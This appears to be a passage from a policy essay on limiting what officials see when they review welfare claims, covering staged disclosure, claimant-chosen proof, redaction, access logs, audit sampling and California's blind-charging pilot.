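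Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a lot, such as whether someone receives treatment for addiction. Someone who asks enough questions can also work out a full record. For example, ten well-chosen questions about whether Irene earns more than a given amount would find any income up to about €10,000 to the nearest €10. An agency should therefore fix the questions in advance and log each one. It should also consider who answers them, since asking Irene's employer would reveal that she receives a housing allowance and that someone doubts her claim.

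Officials need to be willing to move to the next stage. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suspected that, in unclear cases, some prosecutors chose "charge" on the first reading partly to avoid explaining a later change from "dismiss" to "charge". If a benefits official has to justify opening each further document but not revoking a benefit, the easiest course is to open nothing and stop the payment. The agency should require reasons for the revocation as well.

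### Letting Irene decide what to show

Irene knows things about her papers that no official does. She may be happy to send a payslip but not a bank statement, or she may prefer to send a short letter from the bakery explaining the late wages. If the agency accepts any of these, she can prove the same fact with the document she minds sharing least.

Her choice also lets her explain something no database contains. An agency can still check existing records first and write only to the people it could not clear.

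But a person who might lose her rent money is not choosing freely. If Irene doesn't know how much proof is enough, she will probably send everything she has, including pages the agency never wanted. And if most honest claimants volunteer their bank statements because they have nothing to hide, officials may begin to suspect those who don't, although they may only want to keep a divorce or an illness private. Claimants would then have to send their statements to avoid suspicion, even though doing so is officially optional.

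The agency can ease some of this pressure by stating exactly what each document must show and which parts the claimant may black out. It could write, "Send one document that shows which months your March pay covers. You may cover everything else." Officials should not be able to hold a missing optional document against her, and the form should not allow ten uploads when one is enough.

Some people will use the choice of proof to deceive. A claimant with two jobs, for example, can send the payslip from only one. The agency can guard against this by deciding what must be proved and letting the claimant choose only how to prove it. If she must prove her total earnings, a payslip from one job isn't enough.

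### Who handles the file, and for how long

A person or a program has to read the full text to identify what to hide from the reviewer. In California, bc2 sends police reports to a language model in what Poggio describes as a secure and private cloud environment. The state's guidelines suggest that a person correct the software's mistakes by hand, so another employee may read the details that the prosecutor must not see.

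Some offices did not want outsiders to handle their reports. The San Bernardino County District Attorney built its own system after concluding that using an academic institution did not appear to comply with data security law. Riverside County also built its own, while 14 jurisdictions hired private companies, according to Poggio.

An agency faces the same choice about its reviewers. Using a contractor adds another organisation that can lose the files, as happened to Discord's users. An agency's own staff are easier to supervise and usually know the rules better, but in a small town one of them may be Irene's neighbour. An agency that uses contractors can have them work inside its own system, where they can read documents but not download them, and can send cases to reviewers in a different region.

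A log of who opened which file deters snooping only if someone checks it. The simplest check automatically compares each opened file with the reviewer's assigned cases. In a staged review, the log should also record why the reviewer moved to the next stage. A supervisor would then notice a reviewer who always asks for bank statements, even when the payroll record was enough to settle the question. But no log can show that a reviewer who had a good reason to open a file later gossiped about it.

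Keeping documents for less time limits what a thief or a curious employee can find, so the agency could replace Irene's payslip with a brief note once an official has cleared her. But if it deletes every payslip, nobody can later check whether officials clear the right people. The agency can instead choose a random sample of cases as they close and keep the full papers only for those cases until an auditor has read them.

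A random sample of 400 reviews is enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about five percentage points, however many cases the agency reviews. For an agency with 50,000 reviews a year, the 10% that the EDPS gives as an example would mean auditing 5,000. The agency needs a larger sample than 400 if it wants separate rates for each office or group of claimants. Every audit means another person reads the file, so the auditor should see only the documents the official saw, unless the audit is meant to find out whether the official saw too little.

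### When hidden context costs someone a right

One objection to all of these methods is that an official who sees less will take away more rights by mistake. The California pilot gives this some support. After reading only the redacted reports, prosecutors leaned towards charging 282 of 416 people or cases. After reading the full file, they dismissed 95 of those 282 and charged 49 of the 134 they had meant to dismiss, so they changed their minds in 35% of cases. If the first reading had been final, about a third of those they meant to charge would have faced charges that the prosecutors instead dropped a day or two later.

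Most of this change may have little to do with the covered words. The full file also contained photos, videos and reports that arrived after the first reading. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may also have expected the full file to contain more incriminating evidence than it did, or may have judged people more harshly when they couldn't see personal details. Jeff Reisig, the district attorney who introduced blind charging in Yolo County, said in Route Fifty's *Taking Race Out of Criminal Charges* (2021) that his staff could decide from the narrative without the hidden details 99% of the time. The exceptions may be cases where a suspect's appearance matches a witness's description or a name leads to a relevant criminal record.

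The California Department of Justice lists reasons a prosecutor might give for changing a decision, such as a video that reveals a legal defence, a victim's wishes, or a suspect who has since produced a valid driving licence. An official who is about to end someone's benefit needs to be able to learn facts like these.

The objection therefore applies when a fact's meaning depends on its circumstances. A reviewer who sees only Mark's photo cannot know that a nurse asked for it. An Australian official deciding whether it is appropriate to cancel a job seeker's payment needs to know that she is about to lose her home, so hiding her housing situation as sensitive would make the decision worse. In such cases the reviewer should open more of the file, or ask the person, before taking anything away.

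The objection does not apply to cases that depend on a single checkable fact. A British official who sees that a child was born after the parent's trip abroad does not need the family's bank statements to drop the flag. The objection also does not apply to details that cannot change the result. If the €1,500 limit applies to pay before deductions, the court-ordered deduction on Irene's payslip does not affect her allowance, and the official can decide her case correctly without knowing about the debt.
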